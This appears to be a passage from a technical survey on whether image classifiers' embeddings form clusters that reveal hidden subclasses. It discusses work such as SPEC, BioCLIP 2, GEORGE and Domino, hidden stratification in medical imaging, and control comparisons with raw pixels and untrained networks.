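The exception was the pets dataset, where subclass labels helped considerably. Some of its breeds are also subclasses in living-17 and entity-13, so the finer labels taught the network distinctions the test required. Learning to tell four kinds of bear apart would help much less with distinguishing types of land use or flowers. The iNaturalist experiments described earlier fit this pattern, since finer labels greatly improved retrieval of species from the same dataset.

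Nguyen and Kornblith conclude that superclass supervision provides most of the information that helps cluster outside datasets. The comparison shows that subclass labels add little beyond superclass labels, but it doesn't measure how much the superclass labels contribute. Measuring that would require a network trained on the same BREEDS photographs without labels.

The closest comparison is BYOL, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of a photograph, much as Grafit's instance objective does. The BYOL network had learned from all of ImageNet, which has roughly ten to twenty times as many photographs as a BREEDS dataset.

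BYOL produced purer clusters than the networks trained with labels on BREEDS, even for pets. But its clusters for pets and cars, the two fine-grained datasets, were less pure than those of a ResNet-50 trained with labels on all of ImageNet. A larger and more varied set of training photographs can therefore matter more than labels, though labels still help with fine distinctions when the photographs are the same.

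### Labels help near the training data and hurt far from it

Lowe and colleagues made a broader comparison between networks trained with and without labels. All the networks learned from the same 1,000-class ImageNet photographs, so differences in training data can't explain differences between them. The label-free methods included MoCo-v3, DINO and VICReg, which also match altered copies of a photograph, and MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image.

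The researchers clustered 26 datasets and averaged AMI over six clustering procedures. They then continued training the label-free networks on ImageNet labels and repeated the test. The table gives average differences in percentage points of AMI and leaves out MAE, which clusters poorly before this extra training.

| Test datasets | Label-free networks compared with supervised ones | Effect of adding ImageNet labels to label-free networks |
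|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes and similar images | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| Familiar classes in altered images, such as sketches | −7.5 | +8.1 |
| New classes in similar images | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Fine-grained classes | No significant difference | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Very different images, such as satellite photographs | +4.1 | −5.8 |

The last column is good evidence that labels affect the clusters, because it compares the same networks before and after labelled training. Learning ImageNet's classes improved the clusters for images similar to ImageNet's, including images of classes absent from ImageNet, but worsened them for images unlike ImageNet's.

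The average for fine-grained classes combines very different results from individual datasets. Supervised networks did better on cars and North American birds, while networks trained without labels did better on aircraft and flowers. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the result depends on how closely each dataset resembles ImageNet.

Neither kind of training separated species well. On iNaturalist 2021, which has 10,000 species, all the networks scored highly on broad groups such as kingdom and phylum. At the species level, none exceeded 10% on a version of AMI that measures the share of label information that the clusters explain.

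A low score can also mean that the clusters follow something other than the labels, as with the texture clusters in early layers. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, Lowe and colleagues noticed that the clusters corresponded more to the colour and font of the digits than to which digit was shown.

The training method also affects how strongly the background influences the clusters. Lowe and colleagues used images in which the main object appears on another photograph's background, either from the same class or chosen at random. The random backgrounds lowered the AMI of every network:

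| Network | Background from the same class | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 71% | 60% |
| ResNet-50, VICReg | 58% | 40% |
| Vision Transformer, supervised | 66% | 51% |
| Vision Transformer, MoCo-v3 | 65% | 44% |
| Vision Transformer, DINO | 73% | 61% |

Networks trained without labels do not all cluster images the same way. VICReg and MoCo-v3 lost more than the supervised networks with the same architecture. A network can match two copies of a photograph by using the background as well as the object, whereas ImageNet's labels mostly describe the object. The DINO transformer was an exception, perhaps because it had learned to focus on the main object.

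### Breed or posture?

Lowe and colleagues tested networks trained only on ImageNet. CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used models, learned from much larger collections. CLIP matches images with captions, while DINOv2, a successor to DINO, trains on images alone. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, developed a way to find groups of images that one model clusters and another does not.

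Their method, SPEC, begins with a table of similarities for each model. Entry (i, j) of the table K is close to 1 if the model gives images i and j similar embeddings, and close to 0 if not. With n images, SPEC computes

Λ = (K₁ − K₂)/n

and finds the eigenvectors of Λ. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per image, that multiplying by Λ only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue.

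Suppose two models compare four photographs, which show a sitting beagle, a standing beagle, a sitting poodle and a standing poodle. Model 1 gives two photographs a similarity of 1 if they show the same breed and 0 otherwise, and model 2 does the same for posture. The method finds how each model groups the photographs without using labels. The largest eigenvalue of Λ is 0.5, and its eigenvector, proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), divides the photographs by breed. The smallest eigenvalue is −0.5, and its eigenvector, proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1), divides them by posture.

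Jalali and colleagues applied SPEC to ImageWoof, a set of ten ImageNet dog breeds. The main groups that DINOv2 captured and CLIP did not were mostly breeds, while those that CLIP captured and DINOv2 did not were mostly dogs in similar postures. The two models thus clustered the same natural superclass differently, though neither had trained on a single "dog" label.

CLIP's training captions may explain this. Someone describing a photograph may write that a dog is lying on a sofa without naming the breed. Learning to match photographs to such captions would reward CLIP for representing posture, at least for some photographs. Jalali and colleagues did not test this explanation.

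Another experiment used photographs from ten ImageNet classes with misleading words printed on them. CLIP grouped the photographs by the printed words, while DINOv2 grouped them by the objects. Text in an image is useful for matching it to a caption, so this result also fits the idea that CLIP groups images by the features that were useful in its training.

Jalali and colleagues identified the dog-breed groups by looking at them and gave no AMI or purity for breed. SPEC also finds only differences between models, so CLIP may separate breeds too, but less strongly than DINOv2 does. The two models learned from different images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training objective. Lowe and colleagues left DINOv2 out of their tests because its training data covers the kinds of images in all the common test datasets. DINOv2 was probably trained on many unlabeled photographs of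 these breeds.

Jalali and colleagues also showed that further training can change the groupings. They trained CLIP on ImageNet photographs, adding a loss term that penalised the largest difference between CLIP's similarity table and DINOv2's. CLIP's main groups then followed the objects instead of the printed words. A linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.2% to 73.9%, compared with 79.0% for DINOv2.

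### Broad groups recur across objectives

Models trained with different objectives can still form similar groups. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found considerable overlap in the penultimate layers of 162 models, which included classifiers, networks trained without labels and models trained on captions. For each model, they computed the similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, so the photographs with the highest weights form a loose group. The researchers then measured how closely each dimension matched a dimension in every other model.

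People looked at the 64 highest-weighted photographs for each dimension in a sample and judged what the photographs had in common. Among the dimensions that recurred most across models, 80% reflected a shared object or concept, such as animals or food, sometimes along with a similar appearance. Among those that recurred least, people found no clear pattern in 78%.

None of the objective, the architecture or the training data explained which dimensions recurred across models. But the dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much to its image similarities as the shared ones, so the models still differ substantially. Many of the shared groups are also broad. Mahner and colleagues did not cluster breeds or other subclasses, so CLIP and DINOv2 could both group dogs together but divide them differently.

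### Species labels can preserve differences within a species

*BIOCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of whether subclasses stay distinct when they share a label. The researchers trained a Vision Transformer on 214 million photographs of living things from about 952,000 taxa. The text labels gave an organism's scientific name, common name and place in the biological hierarchy, but not its sex or whether it was young or adult. A species is therefore the superclass here, and "juvenile" and "adult" are its hidden subclasses.

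The loss for an image with embedding z and correct label s is

L = −log [exp(z·c_s/τ) / Σ_k exp(z·c_k/τ)],

where c_k is the embedding of text label k and τ is a constant. This is softmax cross-entropy with text embeddings in place of the classifier's weights.

We can write the image embedding as z = μ_s + δ, where μ_s is the embedding of the species label and δ is how this individual differs from it. If δ is at right angles to every label embedding, it changes none of the scores, so it doesn't change the loss. Beagles and poodles can separate in a classifier trained on "dog" for the same reason.

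Gu and colleagues extend the argument to small differences that are not exactly at right angles. For well-separated species, they show that δ changes the loss by approximately

(1/2τ²) [Σ_k w_k (δ·μ_k)² − (δ·μ_s)²],

where μ_k is the embedding of label k and w_k is the probability the model gives to species k for an image located exactly at μ_s. Only the parts of δ that point along label embeddings appear in this formula. The difference between a juvenile and an adult can therefore remain large if it lies in other directions.

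With 952,000 labels and only 768 dimensions, however, there may be no direction at right angles to every label. Unrelated species have tiny weights w_k, so in practice δ mainly has to be at right angles to the directions that distinguish a species from its close lookalikes. The theorem explains only why the loss permits such differences. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved why the differences become easier to separate with more data.

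Their experiments show that this happens. They trained versions of the model on 1 million, 10 million, 50 million and 214 million photographs and measured two quantities. The first was the share of the juvenile–adult or male–female difference that lies in the directions separating species. If the difference extends 3 units in those directions and 4 units at right angles to them, the share is 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.36. The share fell as the training set grew.

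The other quantity was the squared distance between the two groups' centres, divided by the sum of their variances. With more data, the centres moved closer together, but the scatter around each centre shrank even faster, so this ratio rose. Similarly, in the numerical example about neural collapse, subclasses remained separable while the whole superclass shrank.

Gu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the frozen embeddings to tell juveniles from adults, and males from females. With more training data, these classifiers became more accurate, and classifiers that had learned species from juvenile photographs became better at recognising the adults. The model therefore learned what the two life stages share while still representing the difference between them.

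This is strong evidence that classifiers trained on subclass labels can recover the hidden subclasses. The evidence for clusters is weaker because it comes from t-SNE plots of a few species, and no clustering algorithm was used to find the life stages. The model also started from a version of CLIP and kept training on 26 million captioned images, and some of the captions may have mentioned age or sex. But the starting model separated these groups less well, so training on species labels appears to have contributed.

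### Clusters of wild animals

In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) tested BioCLIP 2 and four general-purpose models on automatic-camera photographs of 30 mammal and 30 bird species. Each test used 200 photographs per species. DINOv3 had an average V-measure of 0.817 across many combinations of clustering algorithm and dimension reduction, and DINOv2 averaged 0.769. BioCLIP 2, CLIP and SigLIP averaged between 0.597 and 0.652.

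BioCLIP 2 was trained on species names, so it is surprising that it did so much worse than DINOv2. In Gu and colleagues' own tests on camera photographs, with five labelled examples per species, BioCLIP 2 reached 67.7% accuracy and DINOv2 66.8%. This may be another case where models with similar classification accuracy produce very different clusters.

But model size could explain part of the gap. Markoff and colleagues' DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters and DINOv3 has 840 million, compared with 304 million for BioCLIP 2. Gu and colleagues had used a smaller DINOv2. Camera photographs were also rare in BioCLIP 2's training set, with about 618,000 in its largest source.

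The best fully unsupervised procedure compressed DINOv3's embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, then clustered them with HDBSCAN, which identifies dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It found an average of 33 clusters for the 30 birds and 37 for the 30 mammals, with a V-measure of 0.943. Because t-SNE distorts the embeddings, this score describes the whole procedure and not just the embeddings.

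The mistakes suggest that the clusters follow appearance more than species. Wolves and black-backed jackals often shared clusters, as did two similar-looking birds, the takahē and the Australasian swamphen. Least weasels, which are brown in summer and white in winter, usually split into two clusters. Colourful male red junglefowl separated from the duller females, and some junglefowl joined clusters of domestic chickens.

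Markoff and colleagues used an algorithm that divides the photographs into more than 200 clusters to look for finer groups. One of the researchers examined every image in 643 clusters from seven species. In 165 clusters, nearly all the animals shared a biological trait, such as age, sex or coat colour. Another 128 clusters shared a setting, viewpoint or type of photograph. The researcher saw no obvious shared trait in the rest. The table shows how often some of these clusters appeared in ten random samples of the photographs.

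| Species | What the images in a cluster shared | Samples with such a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Juveniles | 10 of 10 |
| Wolf | Dark fur | 10 of 10 |
| Wolf | Snowy background | 10 of 10 |
| Wolf | Infrared night photograph | 10 of 10 |
| Greater kudu | Males in infrared photographs | 10 of 10 |
| Greater kudu | Males in colour photographs | 5 of 10 |
| Kori bustard | Juveniles | 5 of 10 |
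| Chicken | Males | 3 of 10 |

The dark-furred wolves came from 24 camera locations, so a shared background does not explain their grouping. But only one person judged the clusters, and the researchers chose these species because they had noticed traits in them. Distinguishing a cluster of young wolves from a cluster of wolves photographed in snow requires labels or a person to inspect the images.

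## Can clustering reveal subgroups on which a classifier fails?

A cluster of young wolves matters more if the classifier often gets them wrong. A high average accuracy can hide such a failure, because a rare subclass contributes little to the average. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification, where a class contains unlabelled subsets and the model performs much worse on some than on others.

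Their main example is a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had one, so a network could score well by detecting the drain. A radiologist noticed the problem while reviewing the network's mistakes, many of which were collapsed lungs without a drain.

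The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

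Later work found the same shortcut in two X-ray datasets. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) connects it to a known difference in classifier performance between men and women, who had drains at different rates. When the researchers balanced the data by whether patients had a drain, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether clustering could have found the drains without a radiologist. They ran k-means on the network's features for the collapsed-lung images, with two to five clusters, and looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. In the pair they selected, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster.

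The method failed on a set of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The network's AUC was 0.98 for abnormal images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. But the two selected clusters had similar shares of images with hardware, 29% and 26%, so they would not have revealed this difference.

### How GEORGE works

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni and colleagues turned this idea into GEORGE, a method meant to find subgroups on which the classifier fails and improve performance on them. It needs superclass labels but no subclass labels.

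1. Train a network on the superclass labels and record its penultimate embeddings.
2. Reduce the embeddings to one or two dimensions. The standard tool is UMAP.
3. Within each superclass, fit between 2 and 10 clusters and keep the number with the best silhouette score. The researchers used a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
4. Over-cluster by splitting every cluster into five. A part becomes a cluster of its own if it has a higher silhouette score than the same images had before the split and is not too small.
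5. Train a new network to do as well as possible on whichever cluster has the highest average loss.

The fourth step is there because ordinary clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and the missed groups were frequently the rare subclasses on which the network failed. Starting with a large number of clusters worked less well because it produced meaningless fragments.

The last step uses group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises

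max over clusters c of (1/n_c) Σ loss(image i),

where the sum covers the n_c images in cluster c. Ordinary training minimises the average over all images, so it can sacrifice a small group.

In an example adapted from the paper, each image is described by two numbers. Most images in superclass A lie near (4, 4), and a few lie near (−4, 2). Most images in superclass B lie near (−4, −4), and a few lie near (4, −2). If the small groups are rare enough, ordinary training of a linear classifier produces roughly the rule "A if the two numbers add up to more than 0", which classifies both large groups correctly but both small ones incorrectly. Training for the worst group produces the rule "A if four times the second number exceeds the first", which classifies all four groups correctly.

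The standard description of GEORGE omits that the researchers used UMAP for only two of their four datasets, which matters for interpreting the results. For the other two, Waterbirds and CelebA, they reduced each embedding to a single number, its position relative to the boundary between the two superclasses, and did not over-cluster. That number shows how confidently right or wrong the network is on an image, so clustering it comes close to sorting the images by how badly the network did on them. The researchers call this a "crude but effective heuristic".

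### Precision and recall

Waterbirds consists of photographs of land-birds and water-birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background usually matches the bird, so a network can learn to rely on the background and fail on images where the two don't match. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 6% of the blond people are men. ISIC contains skin lesions labelled benign or malignant, and about half of the benign images show a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. In U-MNIST, the task is to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, and the researchers removed 95% of the 8s.

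Each failing subclass was paired with the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. The figures below are thresholds that a cluster exceeded in the stated share of training runs.

| Subclass | Share of its superclass | Precision | Recall | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
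| Water-birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Land-birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Skin lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |

About 50 of every 1,000 water-birds are on land. A cluster that just met the thresholds would contain about 46 of them and about 194 water-birds on water. It would miss very few of the failures, but someone looking through it would mostly see ordinary water-birds and might not notice what was wrong. The cluster of blond people would be even harder to interpret, with about 53 men and 324 women.

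The skin-lesion cluster has the opposite problem. Nearly every image in it lacks a patch, but it contains only 59% of the images without one, because the algorithm often divided them among several clusters. When the researchers combined these clusters, precision and recall both exceeded 0.97.

Low precision also makes a failure look milder than it is. On Waterbirds, the original network had an accuracy of 97.3% overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true subclass. The 20.5-point drop on the worst cluster reveals a problem but understates the 34-point drop on the worst subclass by more than a third.

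### Does retraining help?

High recall may matter more than high precision for retraining. In the example above, water-birds on land are 5% of all water-birds but 19% of the cluster. Giving the cluster more weight therefore gives these birds more weight too, though much of the extra weight goes to birds that were already easy to classify.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, GEORGE |
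|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% |

Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 97.3% to 95.7% on Waterbirds and from 95.7% to 94.6% on CelebA.

The CelebA gain is weak evidence that the clusters were useful. GEORGE's final network was trained with a lower learning rate and much stronger weight decay than the ordinary network in the table, and both settings could affect performance on the worst group. According to the paper's appendix, GEORGE performed poorly on CelebA even compared with controls that applied the same robust training to the superclasses themselves or to random groups, and its clusters did not identify the subclasses well.

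When the researchers replaced the network's own embeddings with those of BiT, a network others had trained on a very large image collection, the best cluster for blond men had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.68. Retraining then raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, compared with 89.3% when training with the true subclass labels.

The original network's embeddings may still have distinguished men from women, because GEORGE reduced each embedding to one number, while the researchers clustered the full BiT embeddings of 2,048 numbers. On the other three datasets, the BiT embeddings did worse than the network's own. On the handwritten digits, the 8s never formed a cluster of their own when the researchers used BiT.

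The researchers also could not have used the silhouette score to decide when to switch to BiT, because the score was lower for BiT on every dataset, including CelebA, where BiT was much better.

### The biopsied lesions

GEORGE also found a subgroup that the researchers were not looking for. In 70% of the runs on skin lesions, the benign images without a patch split into distinct clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the others. Clinicians had presumably found the lesions in that cluster harder to judge by eye.

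The network also performed worse on them. Its AUC for telling malignant lesions from benign ones was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the benign lesions were limited to those without a patch, and 0.875 when they were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. A clinic that relied on the overall figure would overestimate how much the network could help with doubtful cases.

Finding the group did not improve the classifier, which had an AUC of 0.876 after retraining. Robust training with the true subclass labels did not help either. The researchers suspect that these lesions are inherently hard to classify, a problem that reweighting the groups cannot fix. Clustering was still useful, because the researchers could interpret the cluster using records of which lesions had needed a biopsy.

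In 60% of runs on the digits, clustering split the 7s into two groups, one made up largely of 7s with a bar through the stem. The network's accuracy on the barred 7s was below 90%, lower than on the 8s that the researchers had deliberately made rare.

### Why an accuracy gap implies some separation

If a classifier is more accurate on one subclass than on another of the same class, their penultimate embeddings must be distributed differently. The classifier's prediction for an image depends only on that image's embedding, so identical distributions would give equal accuracy.

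*No Subclass Left Behind* gives a simple calculation. Suppose a superclass has two subclasses of equal size, and the network classifies a fraction x of the first and a smaller fraction y of the second correctly. Now divide the images into those the network got right and those it got wrong. The first subclass makes up

x/(x + y)

of the correct images, and the second makes up

(1 − y)/(2 − x − y)

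of the incorrect ones. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, these shares are 60% and 80%. Someone who guessed "first subclass" for every correct image and "second subclass" for every incorrect one would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the accuracies were 100% and 0%, the guesses would all be right.

When the failing subclass is rare, it accounts for a smaller share of the mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 water-birds are on land, and the network classifies 60% of these and 95% of the others correctly. It misclassifies 20 birds on land and about 48 on water. The birds on land are then about 30% of the mistakes, which is six times their share of all water-birds but still a minority. This helps explain the low precision in the table of clusters.

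The argument also applies only if the network makes mistakes on the images being clustered. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, note that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. If the fit is perfect, both accuracies are 100% and the calculation gives no information, even if the network does much worse on new images from one subclass. They therefore look for failing groups in held-out images. GEORGE clusters training images, but on Waterbirds and CelebA its developers first trained the network with strong weight decay, which they say pushes images further apart along the direction that determines the loss.

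Subclasses can also have different distributions without forming separate clusters, as the rectangle of beagles and poodles showed. The bone X-rays may be a real example, since the network performed very differently on two kinds of abnormality but k-means did not separate them.

### Separation without failure, and failure without separation

A classifier can separate two subclasses and still be equally accurate on both. In Coarse CIFAR-10, for example, airplanes and dogs formed separate groups although the network classified both correctly. This is possible because a network can place two subclasses far apart on the same side of its decision boundary. So most clusters may not indicate a failure, and someone looking for failures has to check each cluster's accuracy, which requires superclass labels.

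Two subclasses are also not guaranteed to be distinguishable when the classifier is equally accurate on both. If x = y, the calculation above gives 50% for both shares, so sorting images by whether the classifier got them right doesn't help tell the subclasses apart. They might still differ in some other direction of the embedding, or they might overlap completely.

Whether clustering finds a subclass depends on which features are clustered. Suppose beagles lie near (2, 0) and poodles near (2, 5), and the network predicts "dog" whenever the first number is positive. Clustering both numbers separates the breeds easily, but clustering only the first, as GEORGE did in effect for Waterbirds and CelebA, cannot separate them. This may be acceptable for finding current failures, since the network classifies both breeds correctly. But a method that uses only errors is a poor way to list the subclasses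 in a dataset, and it could miss one that the network starts to misclassify when the camera or the hospital changes.

### The model's own embeddings or a general-purpose encoder?

Most of the recent methods described below cluster embeddings from a separate model, often CLIP, partly because a classifier's training may suppress the differences that cause its failures. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between X-ray machines, so failures caused by it can be invisible in their embeddings.

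A subgroup with lower accuracy must leave some trace in the embedding, because the embedding determines the classifier's errors. But the trace may be small compared with other differences between the images, so a clustering algorithm could easily miss it.

Halimi and colleagues instead cluster the images' frequency spectra, which measure how much of each image is fine detail and how much is broad shapes. The classifier's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and proportions of sick patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. Image quality is therefore related to failure, but this comparison doesn't show that clustering the classifier's own embeddings would have missed the same groups.

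A separate encoder has the opposite weakness. The classifier's predictions do not depend on it, so a failing subgroup may not look different in its embeddings, as when BiT failed to isolate the 8s. Many methods therefore add information about the classifier's behaviour. *AIA²* (2026), which deals with text, justifies combining input similarity with predictions on the grounds that clusters based only on inputs ignore what the model does with them, while clusters based only on predictions mix unrelated inputs.

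Yu and colleagues combine CLIP embeddings with the classifier's loss. They give each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximise

Σ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small. The first term favours images the classifier gets wrong, and the second favours images that resemble one another. Among blond people in CelebA, this method selected a group on which accuracy was 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for all blond people. The images that the researchers sampled from it were all of men.

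In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on datasets with known failing groups. Domino, which they describe as using CLIP embeddings and information about errors, was usually better than GEORGE at producing clear examples of these groups. The first number in each cell is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster that belonged to the failing group. The second is the share for the whole cluster.

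| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| CelebA (classifying sex) | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.12 / 0.13 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

Domino has the higher first number on every dataset, although its lead on CelebA and MNIST-Sum is within the variation between runs. GEORGE has the higher second number on Waterbirds and MNIST-Sum. On Waterbirds, someone looking at Domino's ten best examples would probably notice the problem, but only one in 20 images in the whole cluster belonged to the failing group.

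Konforti and colleagues suggest that k-means did badly because it uses no information about errors. That cannot be the full explanation if GEORGE did much better, since they describe it as clustering a two-dimensional projection within each class, which doesn't use errors either. Comparing Domino with GEORGE also cannot show that CLIP's embeddings are better than the classifier's own, because the two methods differ in their use of errors as well as in their encoders.

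In medicine, clustering has revealed classifier failures that grouping patients by recorded attributes did not. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, divided chest X-rays into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose encoder. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. No group based on recorded attributes, such as age and sex, had accuracy that low.

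They also found a group of 738 skin lesions on which accuracy was only 5%. All but 17 of the lesions were benign, so the classifier must have called nearly all of them malignant. The clustering gave the classifier's predictions a large weight, so it would tend to group lesions called malignant together. When malignant lesions are very rare, most such calls are likely to be wrong, which makes the low accuracy less surprising than it looks. The lesions may still share a visible feature, but the low accuracy alone doesn't show that.

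The choice of encoder seems to have less effect on the size of the accuracy gaps than on which groups appear. Bissoto and colleagues found similar gaps with CLIP and with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also reports similar gaps, but 4 of BiomedCLIP's 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none of CLIP's. The paper suggests combining encoders to find a wider range of groups.

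Researchers can also adjust an encoder's embeddings to favour a particular kind of group. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average embedding of each class from the embeddings of its images before clustering. This is meant to remove what images in a class share, mainly the object, and leave differences in the surroundings. It would be better suited to finding water-birds on land than to finding an unusual species of water-bird.

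## Does a cluster show that the network has learned the subclass?

Suppose clustering recovers the beagles from a network trained only on the label "dog". Whether the network has "learned" beagles depends on what we mean by the word. There are at least three possibilities, each of which needs different evidence:

1. The embedding still contains information that distinguishes beagles from other dogs. A linear probe that works on new images is enough to show this. The probes that Xu, Touvron and their colleagues fitted to coarse-label networks show it for ImageNet's fine classes.
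2. Training has arranged the images into groups by breed. To show this, the clusters must match the breeds better than clusters of raw pixels, or of an untrained network's embeddings, do.
3. The network uses what is specific to beagles to reach the answer "dog". To show this, someone has to remove whatever is specific to beagles and check whether the network still recognises them as dogs.

A good match between clusters and breeds shows that the network retains information about breed. It is only partial evidence that training arranged the groups, and it doesn't show that the network uses them.

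### Similar scores, different clusters

If training reliably arranges images by subclass, two training runs of the same network should produce similar clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks three times from different random starting weights. The three runs had very similar AMI at every layer. But when the researchers used ARI to compare the clusters from one run with those from another, the score was low for most layers of both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

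Two clusterings can match the breeds equally well but match each other poorly, because AMI depends on how many images of each breed are in each cluster, not on which images those are. Suppose a superclass has 100 beagles and 100 poodles, and each run puts 70 of each breed in the right cluster. Both runs then have the same AMI with the breeds and the same ARI, 0.16. If the runs make their mistakes independently, 49 of the beagles are in the right cluster both times and 9 are in the wrong one both times. The same is true of the poodles, so the runs agree on 116 of the 200 images, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the ARI between them is 0.02. If both runs misplaced the same 60 images, the ARI between them would be 1.

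The table extends the example to other levels of accuracy, still assuming independent mistakes.

| Images in the right cluster | ARI with the breeds | ARI between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Clusters in natural superclasses match the subclasses only weakly, so low agreement between runs is not surprising. Each run may contain the same weak subclass signal plus its own errors.

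Agreement also varied with depth. On natural superclasses, the VGG-16 runs agreed most at the first convolutional layer, while the ResNet-50 runs agreed relatively well at the start and near the end. On shuffled superclasses, agreement rose in the late layers of both networks and was highest where the clusters best matched the subclasses, such as in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16.

The early peak in VGG-16 shows that repeatable clusters are not necessarily subclasses. AMI is low at that layer, so the clusters probably reflect something else, such as colour or brightness, which depends little on what the network has learned. The late agreement on shuffled superclasses is better evidence that training arranged the images by subclass, because those clusters match the subclasses and are also similar across runs.

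These results make it risky to interpret the clusters from a single run. One network might have a cluster of balls photographed on grass, which suggests that it groups balls by setting, while a second network with the same AMI might have no such cluster. Repeating the training would help show whether a cluster recurs.

Some of the disagreement could also come from the clustering algorithm. Ward linkage never undoes a merger, so a small difference between two networks' embeddings could change an early merger and all the later ones. Clustering one network's embeddings several times, leaving out a few images each time, would show how much of the disagreement arises this way.

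### What clusters exist without training?

Clusters can partly match subclasses even without training, so testing whether the network has learned a subclass requires comparing its clusters with those from raw pixels and from an untrained network of the same design.

Lowe and colleagues called the performance of both controls negligible. This is fair for most photographs of objects, but their full results contain large exceptions. The table gives AMI in percent, averaged over six clustering procedures.

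| Dataset | Raw pixels | Untrained ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| North American birds | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 4 | 57 |
| Flowers | 16 | 13 | 62 |
| Satellite photographs | 21 | 22 | 66 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 48 | 37 | 63 |
| Handwritten digits | 54 | 37 | 71 |

Nearly all of the score for birds comes from training, whereas raw pixels alone give about three-quarters of the score for digits. One of the six procedures, spectral clustering, groups images that are linked through chains of near neighbours. It scored 70% on digits with both the raw pixels and the trained network's embeddings, so a researcher who tested only the trained network might have concluded that it had learned to separate the digits.

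The untrained ResNet-50 did not beat raw pixels by more than one percentage point on any dataset, and on digits it did much worse. But Alain and Bengio found that a network's random layers made digits easier for a linear probe to recognise. An untrained network can therefore make information easier to read out without making the images cluster by it.

The table covers whole datasets and a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it doesn't show how much coarse labels contribute to subclass clusters. Touvron and colleagues came closest to testing this by comparing an untrained network with one trained on six kingdoms, but they measured nearest neighbours rather than clusters.

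Nguyen and Kornblith report neither control for the BREEDS datasets. This matters most for natural superclasses, where AMI is so low that a score of a few hundredths from pixels alone could account for much of it. It matters less for shuffled superclasses, although a bird may be fairly easy to tell from an armchair by pixels alone.

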